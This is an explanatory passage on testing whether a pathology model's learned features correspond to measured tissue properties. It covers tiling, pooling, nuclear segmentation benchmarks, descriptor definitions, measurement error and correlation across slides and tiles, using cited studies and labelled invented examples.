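# Testing whether a pathology model's learned features match measurable tissue properties

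## Learned features, measured tissue properties and three claims about them

Computational pathology uses computers to analyze digitized tissue. Its models take an image of a stained tissue section and return a diagnosis, a tumor grade, a likely mutation or an estimate of survival. Most current models are neural networks, which compute an intermediate list of numbers called a representation or an embedding. These numbers are by-products of training and have no assigned meaning. Pathologists instead describe tissue by properties they can see and measure, such as the number of cells per square millimeter or the size of their nuclei. Researchers compare the numbers with these measured properties to find out what a model has learned. Such comparisons support claims of very different strength, and it is easy to mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

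### From tissue to image

A slide starts as a piece of tissue from a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff fix it in formalin, remove the water with alcohol, embed it in paraffin wax and cut sections usually no thicker than 6 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), as Xu, Sun and colleagues describe in *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* (2025). Sections this thin are almost transparent, so the staff add two dyes. Hematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, pink. The resulting hematoxylin and eosin (H&E) slide shows the shapes of cells and how they are arranged. Its exact colors depend on dye concentration, staining time and many other factors that laboratories rarely record. They also depend on the scanner. Xu and colleagues describe one set of slides that came out pinkish from one scanner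 and more purple from another.

The scanner photographs the slide in thousands of small pieces and stitches them into a single whole-slide image. According to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026), most clinical systems do this at 20× or 40× magnification, and a typical file at 20× takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes. One pixel commonly spans 0.5 microns at 20× and 0.25 microns at 40×, but this varies by scanner. *Nuclear morphological characterisation of lobular carcinoma variants* lists a scanner whose pixels span 0.19 microns at 40×, so the same nucleus covers more pixels in its images. Whole-slide images can measure 100,000 pixels on each side (Couture, *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, 2022), far too many for a neural network to process at once.

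### From tiles to an output

Software removes the empty glass from the image and cuts the rest into small squares called tiles. In *From Patches to Patients*, Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 models and 42 slide-level prediction tasks, using tiles 224, 256 or 512 pixels wide at 20× magnification. Their slides yielded an average of 9,922 tiles each. At half a micron per pixel, the smallest tiles are 112 microns wide, which is enough to show dozens of nuclei but little of the tissue's larger architecture.

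An encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers, then computes one representation for each tile. The slide becomes a table with one row per tile and one column per feature, which is the form that *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) describes for its own evaluation. A diagnosis applies to a patient, though, and not to a tile, so the model has to condense the rows into a single slide-level representation. Engineers call this step pooling. Write zᵢ for the row that belongs to tile i, and aᵢ for the weight of that tile. The slide-level representation is then

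h = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. In mean pooling every tile gets the same weight, 1/n. In attention pooling a small network computes the weights from the tile representations themselves, so that tiles which are informative for the task can count for more. A last layer turns h into the output. In the simplest case it computes a score s = w·h + b, in which w holds one weight for each column of the table and b is a constant.

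Performance on whole slides depends on both the encoder and the pooling method. Boutaj and colleagues ranked their 19 encoders by performance on single tiles and again by performance on whole slides. The two rankings agreed closely under mean pooling (a rank correlation of 0.93) and somewhat less under attention pooling (0.81). These correlations compare performance and give no information about any particular feature. They are still a reason to begin the search at the tile level, though attention pooling also learns how much weight to give each tile.

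The encoder is now usually a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides without diagnostic labels and reused by others for many tasks. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* names two common ways to train one. In contrastive learning, the network typically has to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same tile and different numbers for different tiles. In masked image modelling, it has to fill in hidden parts of an image. Neither task defines a nucleus, a gland or a grade, so if the encoder responds to nuclear size, it does so because nuclear size helped with such a task.

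### A column without a definition, a property with one

A learned feature is one column of the table, or something researchers derive from several columns, such as a weighted combination. Feature 17 is the seventeenth number in the list. Its position carries no information, and a second encoder trained from different random starting values may have nothing similar in that place.

A descriptor is a tissue property with a stated rule for measuring it. *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines 607 descriptors and computes them for five types of cancer. Some are quantities, such as the density of lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) in cancer tissue or the area of dead tissue in square millimeters. Others describe shape. The solidity of a region is 1 if the region is completely filled and lower if it has holes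 or an irregular border. Roughness is the square of the perimeter divided by the area, which gives 16 for a square and 4π, about 12.6, for a circle. Anyone who applies such a rule to the same outline gets the same number. Finding the outline is harder, because software has to locate the cells and regions and makes mistakes.

Nuclear size is one descriptor with an obvious bearing on tumor grade. According to *Development and prognostic validation of a three-level NHG-like deep learning-based model*, the Nottingham system assigns breast tumors a grade of 1, 2 or 3 based on the sum of three scores, each from 1 to 3. The scores cover the formation of gland-like tubules, nuclear pleomorphism (how far the nuclei depart from normal in size and shape) and the number of dividing cells. *Beyond Sulfation* gives the size thresholds for the pleomorphism score: 1 for nuclei less than 1.5 times the size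 of benign ones, 2 for nuclei between 1.5 and 2 times that size, and 3 for anything larger. A model that graded tumors partly by nuclear size would therefore be using a criterion that pathologists recognize, although size is only part of one of the three scores.

In this invented example, a classifier grades tumors from H&E slides. The data are 500 tiles from each of 200 slides, one slide per patient, for a total of 100,000 tiles. The encoder computes a representation of each tile, mean pooling averages the 500 representations from each slide, and the last layer returns a score that is higher for higher grades. Separately, image-analysis software outlines the nuclei in each tile and computes their mean area in square microns. Each tile then has two values to compare, feature 17 of its representation and its mean nuclear area.

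### Associated, readable, used

Feature 17 is *associated* with mean nuclear area if the two vary together in the data examined, so that tiles with larger nuclei tend to have higher values of feature 17. To support this claim, researchers need paired measurements and a correlation coefficient. They also need to account for the similarity of tiles from the same patient, which makes the number of independent cases in the example closer to 200 than to 100,000.

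Published comparisons often have this form, sometimes with the model's output in place of a single feature. Couture describes how Xu and colleagues (not the team behind the stain review) trained a network to predict chromosomal instability, a tendency of tumor cells to gain and lose pieces of chromosomes. They then ran a program that outlines nuclei and found larger cancer-cell nuclei in the regions with high predicted instability. This association between a prediction and a descriptor is a useful lead, but it does not show whether nuclear size had any part in producing the prediction.

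Mean nuclear area is *readable* if a probe can predict it from the representation for patients whose data were not used to fit the probe. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers fit while the encoder stays frozen. Here, they fit it on 150 of the 200 invented patients and use it to predict nuclear area in tiles from the other 50. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on those 50 patients, compared with the accuracy one could reach without the representation. The claim can hold even if no single column follows nuclear area closely, since the probe can add up small contributions from many columns.

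The classifier *uses* nuclear area if its output changes when researchers change only that property or the model's internal representation of it. For example, enlarging the nuclei in a tile without changing their number or color would raise the grade score. Only an intervention can provide this evidence. Researchers can edit the image or generate a second version of it, or they can remove or alter a feature inside the model and measure how the score changes.

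Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies. They use "causal validity" to mean that a highlighted feature influences the model's prediction, and "causability" to mean that an explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A model can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, a classifier that grades by the shade of the hematoxylin uses a real property of the image, but no pathologist would accept that shade as a reason for the grade.

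### Two graders with the same test score

Suppose two classifiers grade tumors, one responding to nuclear size and the other to how dark the stain is. Suppose also that most of the high-grade slides in the training data came from a hospital that stains darkly. If the test slides come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, both classifiers can reach the same accuracy, so the test score may not distinguish them. When a new hospital that stains lightly installs them, the first classifier has a fair chance of continuing to work because large nuclei are still large there, but the second assigns low grades to dangerous tumors.

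Couture observes that studies which test on an independent group of patients typically report a drop in performance, and lists a different hospital, laboratory, scanner or patient population as possible causes. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the drop alone, and they can measure the drop only after someone has collected slides from the new site.

Classifiers can differ in how much they use a feature even when it is equally easy to read from the encoders they are built on. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined four slide-level encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two medical centers. The center of origin was almost perfectly readable from all four. They then trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which center and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, which offered the classifiers a shortcut,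 and measured how much performance fell. The overall loss, relative to above-chance performance before the shortcut, was 6.5 percent with the encoder MOOZY and 24.5 percent with Prov-GigaPath. Knowing only that the center was readable could not have predicted that difference. The degree of readability does carry some information, because across 20 tile-level encoders, the more accurately the center could be recovered, the more strongly it shaped which tiles lay close together in the representation.

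Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that counted performance and generalizability among the essential requirements for AI-based biomarkers and explainability among the recommended ones. That ranking makes sense when developers have already tested a tool in the hospitals that will run it. Explainability is most useful for hospitals where nobody has tested the tool yet, because knowing what the model uses gives some basis for predicting which changes in staining, scanning or patients will do harm.

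### Where a heatmap stops

The usual way to explain a prediction in pathology is a heatmap, a colored overlay that marks the parts of the slide with the most weight or influence. Some heatmaps display attention weights. Others use gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change at each point of the image. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, note that a heatmap shows which regions mattered for one prediction but not which histological features in them were responsible. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same criticism of attention maps in models that predict survival.

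The arithmetic of pooling makes the reason plain. With a linear last layer, the score is

s = a₁(w·z₁) + a₂(w·z₂) + … + aₙ(w·zₙ) + b.

An attention map displays the weights aᵢ. A large weight means that the tile makes up a large share of the slide-level representation, but the tile could have raised or lowered the score. Displaying aᵢ(w·zᵢ), the tile's whole contribution, shows the direction, but w·zᵢ is a sum over all the columns, including feature 17. Both heatmaps give only one value per row of the table, so they cannot answer a question about nuclear area, which requires the values in individual columns.

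Covering a highlighted region and rerunning the model does not solve this problem. If the score falls, the region influenced it, and Innani and colleagues accept this as evidence of causal validity. But the cover removes the nuclei together with their color, their crowding and the tissue between them. It also puts a blank patch where the model's inputs have always had tissue, and the reviewers warn that such artifacts distort the result.

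So someone has to look through the highlighted tiles and name what they have in common. In the constructed example, a pathologist might find large nuclei in nearly all of them and name the feature "nuclear size". But the same tiles could also be darker and more crowded than the rest, and the map would look the same whichever property the feature responded to. Lazard and colleagues tried to automate the naming with a bank of 989 pathology terms. They rated the resulting descriptions from 0 to 1 for correctness and completeness against pathologists' curated reference descriptions for seven tasks. Scoring every term by its similarity to the tiles produced descriptions that averaged 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.09 for terms drawn at random. A method that permits only a small set of terms for each slide reached 0.50. Lazard and colleagues offer the names it produces as hypotheses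 for experts to check.

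## Measuring the tissue properties

After a pathologist or a program proposes the name "nuclear size" for a learned feature, testing that name requires measuring nuclear size in every tile. Software first outlines the nuclei, then sorts them by cell type, divides the tissue into regions, computes values for each nucleus, and summarizes those values per tile and per slide. An error in an early step carries over into the later ones and into the correlation with the learned feature.

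### Finding and outlining nuclei

The program has to assign each pixel to the background or to a particular nucleus. Touching nuclei make this hard, because a program that outlines two as one records a single nucleus with about twice the area. *CellViT++* (Hörst, Rempe and colleagues, 2025) also lists uneven staining and overlap as obstacles.

The older tools separate touching nuclei in different ways. HoVer-Net (2019) predicts each pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the center of its nucleus. These distances jump where two nuclei meet, and the program cuts there. Cellpose (2021) predicts a direction for each pixel that leads toward the center of its cell, then groups the pixels whose paths end in the same place. StarDist predicts the distance from a point inside the nucleus to its border in a fixed set of directions, then connects the border points into a polygon. *Systematic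 evaluation of computational methods for cell segmentation* compared Cellpose, StarDist and four other methods on four image sets and found that performance varied from set to set. Cellpose had the best scores on blood smears, where cells are much less crowded than in a tumor.

Newer tools keep the general approach and start from a larger pretrained encoder. CellViT, the segmentation model inside CellViT++, is the best-known example. Developers usually compare such tools on PanNuke, a collection of about 190,000 annotated nuclei from 19 tissue types, and score them by panoptic quality (PQ). The score relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area that they cover together. A predicted nucleus counts as correct if its IoU with a real one is above 0.5. *NucFuseRank* (2026), a ranking of training datasets, gives the formula as

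PQ = (sum of the IoU values of all matched pairs) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN),

where TP is the number of matched pairs, FP the number of predictions without a real nucleus and FN the number of real nuclei that the program missed. To take invented numbers, suppose that a tile has 100 nuclei and the program draws 90 outlines, 80 of which match with an average IoU of 0.80. The sum is 64, the denominator is 80 + 5 + 10 = 95, and PQ is 0.67.

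Actual scores are close to that. *NucShare* (2026) lists a PQ on PanNuke, ignoring cell type, of 0.660 for HoVer-Net, 0.679 for the largest CellViT and 0.696 for CFR-SAM-H, a newer model. The small version of NucShare reaches 0.683 with about a twentieth of CellViT's parameters. The score has therefore risen by less than 0.04 in seven years. The gain is larger when the program must also get the cell type right, from 0.463 for HoVer-Net to 0.524 for the large version of NucShare. For CellViT++, Hörst and colleagues kept the CellViT segmentation models, and therefore the outlines, unchanged and added a new way to classify the cells.

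The benchmark may account for some of the remaining gap. *LSP-DETR* (2026) points out that nuclei in a tissue section overlap, but PanNuke's annotation rules exclude overlaps. A program that draws nuclei realistically therefore loses points. The paper reports that its model ranked first for outline quality on a score without this penalty.

PQ is also a poor measure of how accurate predicted nuclear areas are. If a predicted outline encloses the whole nucleus, its IoU is the true area divided by the predicted area, so an outline with almost twice the true area still counts as a match. Researchers who want to use nuclear area in any correlation should compare the predicted areas directly with those from hand-drawn outlines on a sample of their own slides.

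The switch to large encoders complicates comparisons between measured tissue properties and learned features. Hörst and colleagues built versions of CellViT on the pathology foundation models UNI and Virchow. If someone measured nuclei with the UNI version and then correlated the results with UNI's features, both would depend on the same pretraining, and a stain that caused errors in one could cause errors in the other. The version with the highest PanNuke score avoids this problem because its encoder comes from the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

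### Cell types and tissue regions

Lymphocytes have small nuclei, so the average nuclear size in a tile falls when immune cells move in, even if the tumor cells stay the same. To measure tumor nuclei alone, the program has to classify each nucleus by cell type. The PanNuke annotations distinguish neoplastic (tumor), inflammatory, connective, dead and other epithelial cells.

Classification errors distort the spread of nuclear area as well as the mean. Suppose every tumor nucleus in a tile measures 60 square microns, but a fifth of the nuclei the program labels as tumor are actually lymphocyte nuclei measuring 25 square microns. The measured mean drops from 60 to 53 square microns, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 14.

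How well software cell counts match pathologists' counts depends on the cell type. Diao and colleagues had several pathologists count cells in 250 small frames, each 75 microns wide, and compared the results with their software's counts. The software's correlation with the pathologists' consensus was above 0.8 for cancer cells and lymphocytes, but only about 0.4 to 0.7 for plasma cells, macrophages and fibroblasts. The pathologists agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the software. When H&E labels are the reference, a fibroblast count is therefore a much noisier descriptor than a lymphocyte count, and better software alone cannot fix this.

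Hörst and colleagues used fluorescent antibodies to mark particular cell types in tissue sections, then transferred the marks to H&E images of the same sections. Classifiers trained on these automatic labels performed nearly as well as classifiers trained on pathologists' labels for lymphocytes, and better for plasma cells. Diao and colleagues compared their image-based values with independent estimates of each cell type's share of a sample, based on RNA sequencing. The rank correlation was 0.55 for white blood cells overall and 0.40 for plasma cells. They expected an imperfect match because the RNA came from a different part of the tumor.

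The program must also divide the tissue into regions, because many descriptors apply to only one region. Diao and colleagues trained separate networks to mark cancer tissue, the surrounding stroma (supporting tissue) and necrosis. For example, the density of lymphocytes in cancer tissue is the number of lymphocytes inside the cancer region divided by the region's area, so a misplaced border changes both the count and the area.

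### From an outline to a number

Once the outlines exist, most descriptors are simple geometry.

| Descriptor | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cell density | N / T | N nuclei in T square millimeters of tissue |
| Nuclear area | A = n · p² | n pixels inside the outline, each p microns wide |
| Eccentricity | √(1 − b²/a²) | a and b are the long and short axes of an ellipse fitted to the nucleus; 0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very long ellipse |
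| Circularity | 4πA / P² | P is the perimeter; 1 for a circle, lower for long or ragged outlines |
| Solidity | A / H | H is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the outline; 1 without dents, lower with them |

The tissue area T should exclude empty glass. A tile 112 microns wide covers about 0.0125 square millimeters, so 50 nuclei give a density of roughly 4,000 per square millimeter. If half of the tile is glass, the density within the tissue is about 8,000 per square millimeter.

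The three shape descriptors respond to different changes. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide has an eccentricity of 0.87 and a circularity of about 0.84, but its solidity is still 1 because it has no dents. A round nucleus with a deep notch has low solidity and an eccentricity near 0. Circularity falls in both cases, so a low value could be due to either elongation or a notch.

Texture describes how light and dark are arranged inside the nucleus. Haralick features, which take their name from the engineer Robert Haralick, start from a table of pixel pairs. The program chooses an offset, for example one pixel to the right, and computes p(i, j), the share of all pairs in which the first pixel has gray level i and the second has gray level j. Two common features are

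contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

correlation = Σ (i − μᵢ)(j − μⱼ) p(i, j) / (σᵢσⱼ),

where the sums run over all pairs of gray levels, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the first and second pixels. Contrast is high if neighboring pixels differ strongly. Correlation is high if a dark pixel tends to have a dark neighbor, and it has nothing to do with the correlation between a descriptor and a learned feature.

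Two small images show what contrast and correlation add to the mean and standard deviation of the gray level. One has alternating black and white columns. The other is 100 pixels wide, with a black left half and a white right half. If black is 0 and white is 1, the striped image has a contrast of 1 and a correlation of −1, while the other has a contrast of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.98. Both images have the same mean and standard deviation. *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers* (Abel, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the interior of a nucleus with means and standard deviations like these, which shuffling the pixels would not change. These measure how dark and how uneven a nucleus is, but they cannot distinguish fine grains from coarse clumps.

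Spatial descriptors use only the positions of the nuclei. The nearest-neighbor distance of nucleus i is the smallest distance from its center to any other center,

dᵢ = min |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all j other than i,

and the tile's value is the mean of all dᵢ. For points scattered at random with density λ, the expected mean is 1/(2√λ), which is 10 microns at 2,500 nuclei per square millimeter. A lower measured value points to clustering and a higher one to regular spacing. Without this comparison the descriptor mostly repeats cell density. It also runs too high at the edge of a tile, where the true nearest neighbor may lie outside. In a tile 112 microns wide, about a third of the area is within 10 microns of an edge.

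Distances in pixels are not comparable across magnifications. Shahid and AlGhamdi (2026), in *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models*, treat two nuclei as neighbors if their centers are less than 40 pixels apart, but one of their two datasets mixes images at 20× and 40×. At the usual pixel sizes, 40 pixels span about 20 microns at 20× and 10 microns at 40×, so the same tissue would have far fewer neighboring pairs at 40×.

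### Mean and spread

Comparing nuclear area with feature 17 requires one number per tile, but a tile has dozens of nuclei. The mean is the usual choice, but it doesn't measure how much the areas vary. Suppose every nucleus in one hypothetical tumor measures 60 square microns, while in another, half measure 30 and half measure 90. Both tumors have a mean of 60, but their standard deviations are 0 and 30. Pleomorphism in the strict sense is variation in size and shape, so only the second tumor is pleomorphic. A tumor with uniformly large nuclei could still score high on the Nottingham size thresholds, because they compare its nuclei with benign ones.

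Pathologists have confused nuclear size with variation in nuclear size. *Nuclear pleomorphism in canine cutaneous mast cell tumors* (Haghofer, Parlak et al., 2024) discusses a grading system for a skin tumor in dogs that includes "karyomegaly", Greek for large nuclei. The system defines it as at least twofold variation in diameter among at least 10 percent of the nuclei, so a tumor whose nuclei were all equally enlarged would not meet the definition.

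In real tumors, the mean and standard deviation of nuclear area are usually correlated. Haghofer and colleagues measured 96 of the dog tumors and found very strong correlations among most descriptors of nuclear area. For instance, the median and the 90th percentile correlated at 0.97 when software drew the outlines. A learned feature that responds only to the mean would therefore also correlate with the standard deviation. Determining which one the feature tracks requires tiles in which one is high and the other low, and a dataset may contain few of these.

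The spread of a nuclear measurement across a slide can differ from the average of the spreads within its tiles. If all tiles have the same number of nuclei, the variance across the slide is the average variance within tiles plus the variance of the tile means. A slide on which half the tiles contain only small nuclei and the other half only large ones has no spread within any tile but a large spread overall. Abel and colleagues compute the standard deviation over all nuclei of one cell type on the slide, which includes both parts. Haghofer and colleagues compute it in three to five small regions and average the results, which leaves out the differences between regions. Both report a "standard deviation of nuclear area", but the values are not interchangeable.

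When the slide-level descriptor is a mean, it should be the average of the 500 tile means, to match the mean pooling in the constructed example. An average over all nuclei would give tiles with more nuclei more weight. Tiles that lack a cell type also need a rule. Shahid and AlGhamdi enter a nuclear area of zero for any cell type missing from a tile. This is convenient for training a classifier, but it would distort a correlation, because the lymphocyte column would then reflect both whether lymphocytes are present and how large their nuclei are.

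### Three published sets

The 607 descriptors of Diao and colleagues fall into six groups. The largest has 208 descriptors of cell proportions and proximity, such as the ratio of lymphocytes to fibroblasts within 80 microns of the tumor border. The others describe clusters of cells (180), the shape of tissue regions (125), cell counts and densities (56), tissue architecture (25), and the area and number of regions (13). No descriptor measures the size or shape of individual nuclei, so the set cannot be used to test feature 17 against nuclear area.

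Abel and colleagues, most of them from the same company, PathAI, filled that gap. They trained a network on more than 29,000 hand-drawn nuclei and then ran it on entire slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer. For each nucleus, they computed 15 values: area, perimeter, the two axes, circularity, eccentricity, solidity, and the mean and standard deviation of four measures of pixel brightness and color. They then took the mean and standard deviation of each value over a slide, which gave 30 descriptors per cell type, or 90 in total for cancer cells, fibroblasts and lymphocytes. They used the standard deviation of cancer nuclear area to measure atypia and found that it rose with two measures of genomic instability.

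Many of the 90 tissue properties are near duplicates. Fibroblast nuclear area, perimeter and the lengths of the two axes had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90, so if feature 17 correlated with all four, that would be closer to one finding than to four.

In *Pathologist-interpretable breast cancer subtyping and stratification from AI-inferred nuclear features*, Barman, Dhruba and colleagues (2025) worked with their pathologists to search both earlier sets for descriptors that match one of the three Nottingham criteria, and kept 25. Twelve of these describe nuclei: the mean and standard deviation of area, perimeter, the two axes, eccentricity and circularity. They then predicted the receptor status of breast tumors from each set and scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

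| Descriptors | HER2-positive | Hormone receptor-positive | Triple-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nuclear | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 25 Nottingham-based | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 607 of Diao and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The list of 12 descriptors did about as well as the list of 607. The shorter list also has an advantage for comparisons with learned features, because searching 607 descriptors produces many more chance correlations.

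### One tissue, several values

The PathAI software is proprietary, so Barman and colleagues rebuilt the 12 nuclear descriptors with HoVer-Net, which let them compare the two tools on the same tumors. The rank correlation between the two versions was above 0.8 for five of the six nuclear properties. It was weaker for circularity, and only 0.47 for the standard deviation of circularity. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tissue, since their method relies on the tiles with the most cancer cells. Rank correlations are also unaffected by constant differences between tools. If one tool drew every nucleus 20 percent larger than the other, the correlation would be perfect, but a study that measured half its slides with each tool could not compare nuclear sizes across all its slides.

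Haghofer and colleagues also found that their software agreed well with careful manual outlines on nuclear size but not on shape, and pathologists said they had difficulty tracing the shapes. One reason may be that small wiggles in an outline cancel out in the area but add up in the perimeter. The formula for circularity squares the perimeter, so a 5 percent error in the perimeter changes circularity by about 10 percent.

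Magnification can shift the values even after conversion to microns. Geubbelmans, Claes and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of whole slide imaging scan settings for computer vision*, scanned a lymph node at 0.11 microns per pixel, made coarser copies of the image at 0.22 and 0.44 microns, and ran StarDist on all three. As the pixels got coarser, StarDist found fewer nuclei and their mean area increased. It missed small nuclei in the coarsest copy. In the original image, it missed or split some large nuclei and probably mistook small dark specks for nuclei. The researchers attribute this to StarDist's training images, which had pixels of about 0.25 microns.

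A one-pixel error in a nucleus's border changes its measured area more when the pixels are larger. For a round nucleus of 50 square microns, which has a radius of about 4 microns, drawing the border one pixel too far out increases the area by 13 percent with pixels of 0.25 microns and by 27 percent with pixels of 0.5 microns. The differences researchers hope to detect can be just as small. In *When artificial intelligence falls short*, a study of lymphomas, the nuclei of aggressive B-cell tumors were on average 15 percent larger than those of slow-growing ones.

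Abel and colleagues converted all sizes to microns and checked whether pixel size still affected the measurements. Within each cancer type, the correlation between pixel size and nuclear length was between −0.15 and 0.21, with no consistent direction, and they concluded that pixel size had not biased their results. That conclusion is reasonable for their data, but the median pixel size was about 0.25 microns in all three cancer types, which suggests that most slides were scanned at 40×. The check therefore has little bearing on a study that mixes 20× and 40× scans.

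Reports conflict on whether the scanner affects measurements of tissue properties. *Nuclear morphological characterisation of lobular carcinoma variants* reports no differences between its two scanners or between magnifications, citing earlier work. *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning*, a review, describes a study in which values from the same slides varied between scanners, especially for shape and stain intensity. Both could be right if nuclear size is stable across scanners and the other properties are not. The scanner can affect color more than the staining does. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, the stain colors of tiles grouped mainly by scanner and less by the institution that had stained the slides.

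Rescanning a slide on the same machine also changes the measured values. Geubbelmans and colleagues scanned their sample three times at each of eight settings. They could match most nuclei between repeats, but the measured areas and colors of matched nuclei differed considerably. Repeat scans agreed most at the coarsest pixel size, which also produced the worst outlines. Consistency between scans is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because blurring can cause the same error in every scan.

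### How error changes a correlation

Suppose a measured value is the true value plus a random error that is unrelated to everything else. The error does not affect how the true value varies with feature 17, but it makes the measured values more scattered, and a correlation coefficient divides by that scatter. The result is

observed r = true r × √reliability,

where reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones. In the constructed example, feature 17 has a true correlation of 0.60 with mean nuclear area, and the software measures area with a reliability of 0.70. Researchers then see 0.60 × √0.70 = 0.50. All these numbers are invented.

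Haghofer and colleagues asked nine pathologists to outline 12 nuclei in each tumor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the reliability of a single pathologist's value, was 0.64 for the mean nuclear area and 0.65 for the standard deviation of nuclear area. With either reliability, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.48. Measuring more nuclei increases reliability because random errors average out. For the same reason, a slide-level mean over 500 tiles is usually more reliable than the mean of a single tile, so the correlation can be higher for slides than for tiles even if the model treats every tile alike.

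This weakening, which statisticians call attenuation, makes it risky to rank descriptors by their correlations. Suppose feature 17 had a true correlation of 0.60 with both nuclear area and circularity, but the reliability was 0.85 for area and 0.40 for circularity. The observed correlations would be 0.55 and 0.38. A researcher might conclude that the feature responds more to size than to shape, when the software is just worse at measuring shape.

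Dividing the observed correlation by √reliability recovers the true correlation, provided that the reliability estimate covers all the random error. Running the same program twice on the same image doesn't give such an estimate, because the two results will be identical and suggest a reliability of 1, however inaccurate the outlines are. Repeat scans and second annotators give better estimates, although they still miss any error that both measurements share.

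The formula fails if the measurement error is correlated with the learned feature, which staining can easily cause. Suppose feature 17 responds almost entirely to the darkness of the stain, and the software draws larger outlines on darker slides. Suppose this error makes up 30 percent of the variance in measured area. If the feature correlates with the error at 0.91 and with true area at 0, its correlation with measured area is 0.91 × √0.30 = 0.50. The reliability is again 0.70 and the observed correlation is again 0.50, but the true correlation is now zero.

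*K-CLUE* (2026) documents an error of this kind on slides stained for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. A brown dye marks the nuclei that contain it, and the rest are blue. HoVer-NeXt and CellViT++, which were trained mainly on H&E images, found only 54 and 50 percent of all nuclei and often missed the brown ones. StarDist, which depends more on shape than on color, found 64 percent. Either of the first two tools would undercount the cells in a tile with many dividing cells, so a learned feature that responded to brown would correlate negatively with measured cell density even if true density never changed.

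Detection can be much better on H&E slides, which have no brown nuclei. Reviewers who corrected StarDist's output for Geubbelmans and colleagues found only 194 false detections among 20,349, along with 1,380 missed nuclei. But those figures come from a single lymph node with one staining, so they cannot show whether errors increase on darker or paler slides. Researchers can check this by outlining nuclei by hand on some of their darkest and palest slides and comparing the software's error in the two groups.

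## Correlating single features with a tissue property

Once software has measured a property in every tile, researchers can correlate it with one column of the table of representations. The calculation takes seconds, but it is harder to decide what counts as one observation and how to interpret the strongest correlation among thousands.

### From two columns to one coefficient

Foroughi pour, White and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning features encode interpretable morphologies within histological images*, made this comparison for 19 types of cancer. Their slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that pairs tumor slides with genetic data. They cut each slide into tiles 512 pixels wide, kept those that were at least half tissue, and ran them through InceptionV3, which computes 2,048 features per tile. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection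 of ordinary photographs, and not on tissue images.

For each slide, the researchers took the median of every feature over all tiles. They also counted the cells in each tile with Cellpose and used the median count as the slide's cell density, which works because the tiles have a fixed size and magnification. Each slide then had one value x for a feature and one value y for cell density. The Pearson correlation across slides is

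r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all slides.

The median of a feature's tile values can miss anything that occupies a minority of the tissue. Suppose a slide has 500 tiles, and feature 17 is 5 in the 50 tiles with tumor and 1 everywhere else. Its mean is 1.4 and its median is 1. A second 500-tile slide with 200 tumor tiles has a mean of 2.6, but its median is still 1. A classifier with mean pooling receives 1.4 and 2.6, so the mean is the value to correlate if the question is about that classifier. However, a few folded or blurred tiles barely affect the median. Ndubuisi (2026), in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, averaged about 200 tiles per patient.

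Pooling also requires enough measurements. *TuMAP* (2026), a method for measuring the small tubes in kidney tissue, uses a patient's median nuclear measurements only if they come from at least 30 suitable nuclei.

The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks, so it measures whether one value tends to rise with the other, even if the relationship is not linear, and it is much less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose feature 17 and nuclear area are unrelated in 199 patients, but a fold in one more patient's tissue pushes both values 10 standard deviations above the mean. The Pearson correlation over all 200 is then about 0.33, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.01. The Pearson correlation is still justified when the model's last layer is linear, because such a layer responds to the feature's actual value and not to its rank. Reporting both takes little extra work, and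 a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the scatter plot.

### 100,000 tiles from 200 patients

Foroughi pour and colleagues computed correlations across slides. Tiles from one patient resemble one another because they share a tumor and a stain. Many researchers would still rather correlate across tiles because there are far more of them. The constructed example, whose numbers are all invented, has 100,000 tiles from 200 patients. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) argues that the independent unit is the slide or the patient, and that pixel-level reporting overstates the number of observations by two or three orders of magnitude.

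The intraclass correlation (ICC), which also serves to estimate the reliability of a measurement, expresses how alike the tiles from one patient are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between patients. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) estimates it for several slides per patient, and the formula works for tiles too:

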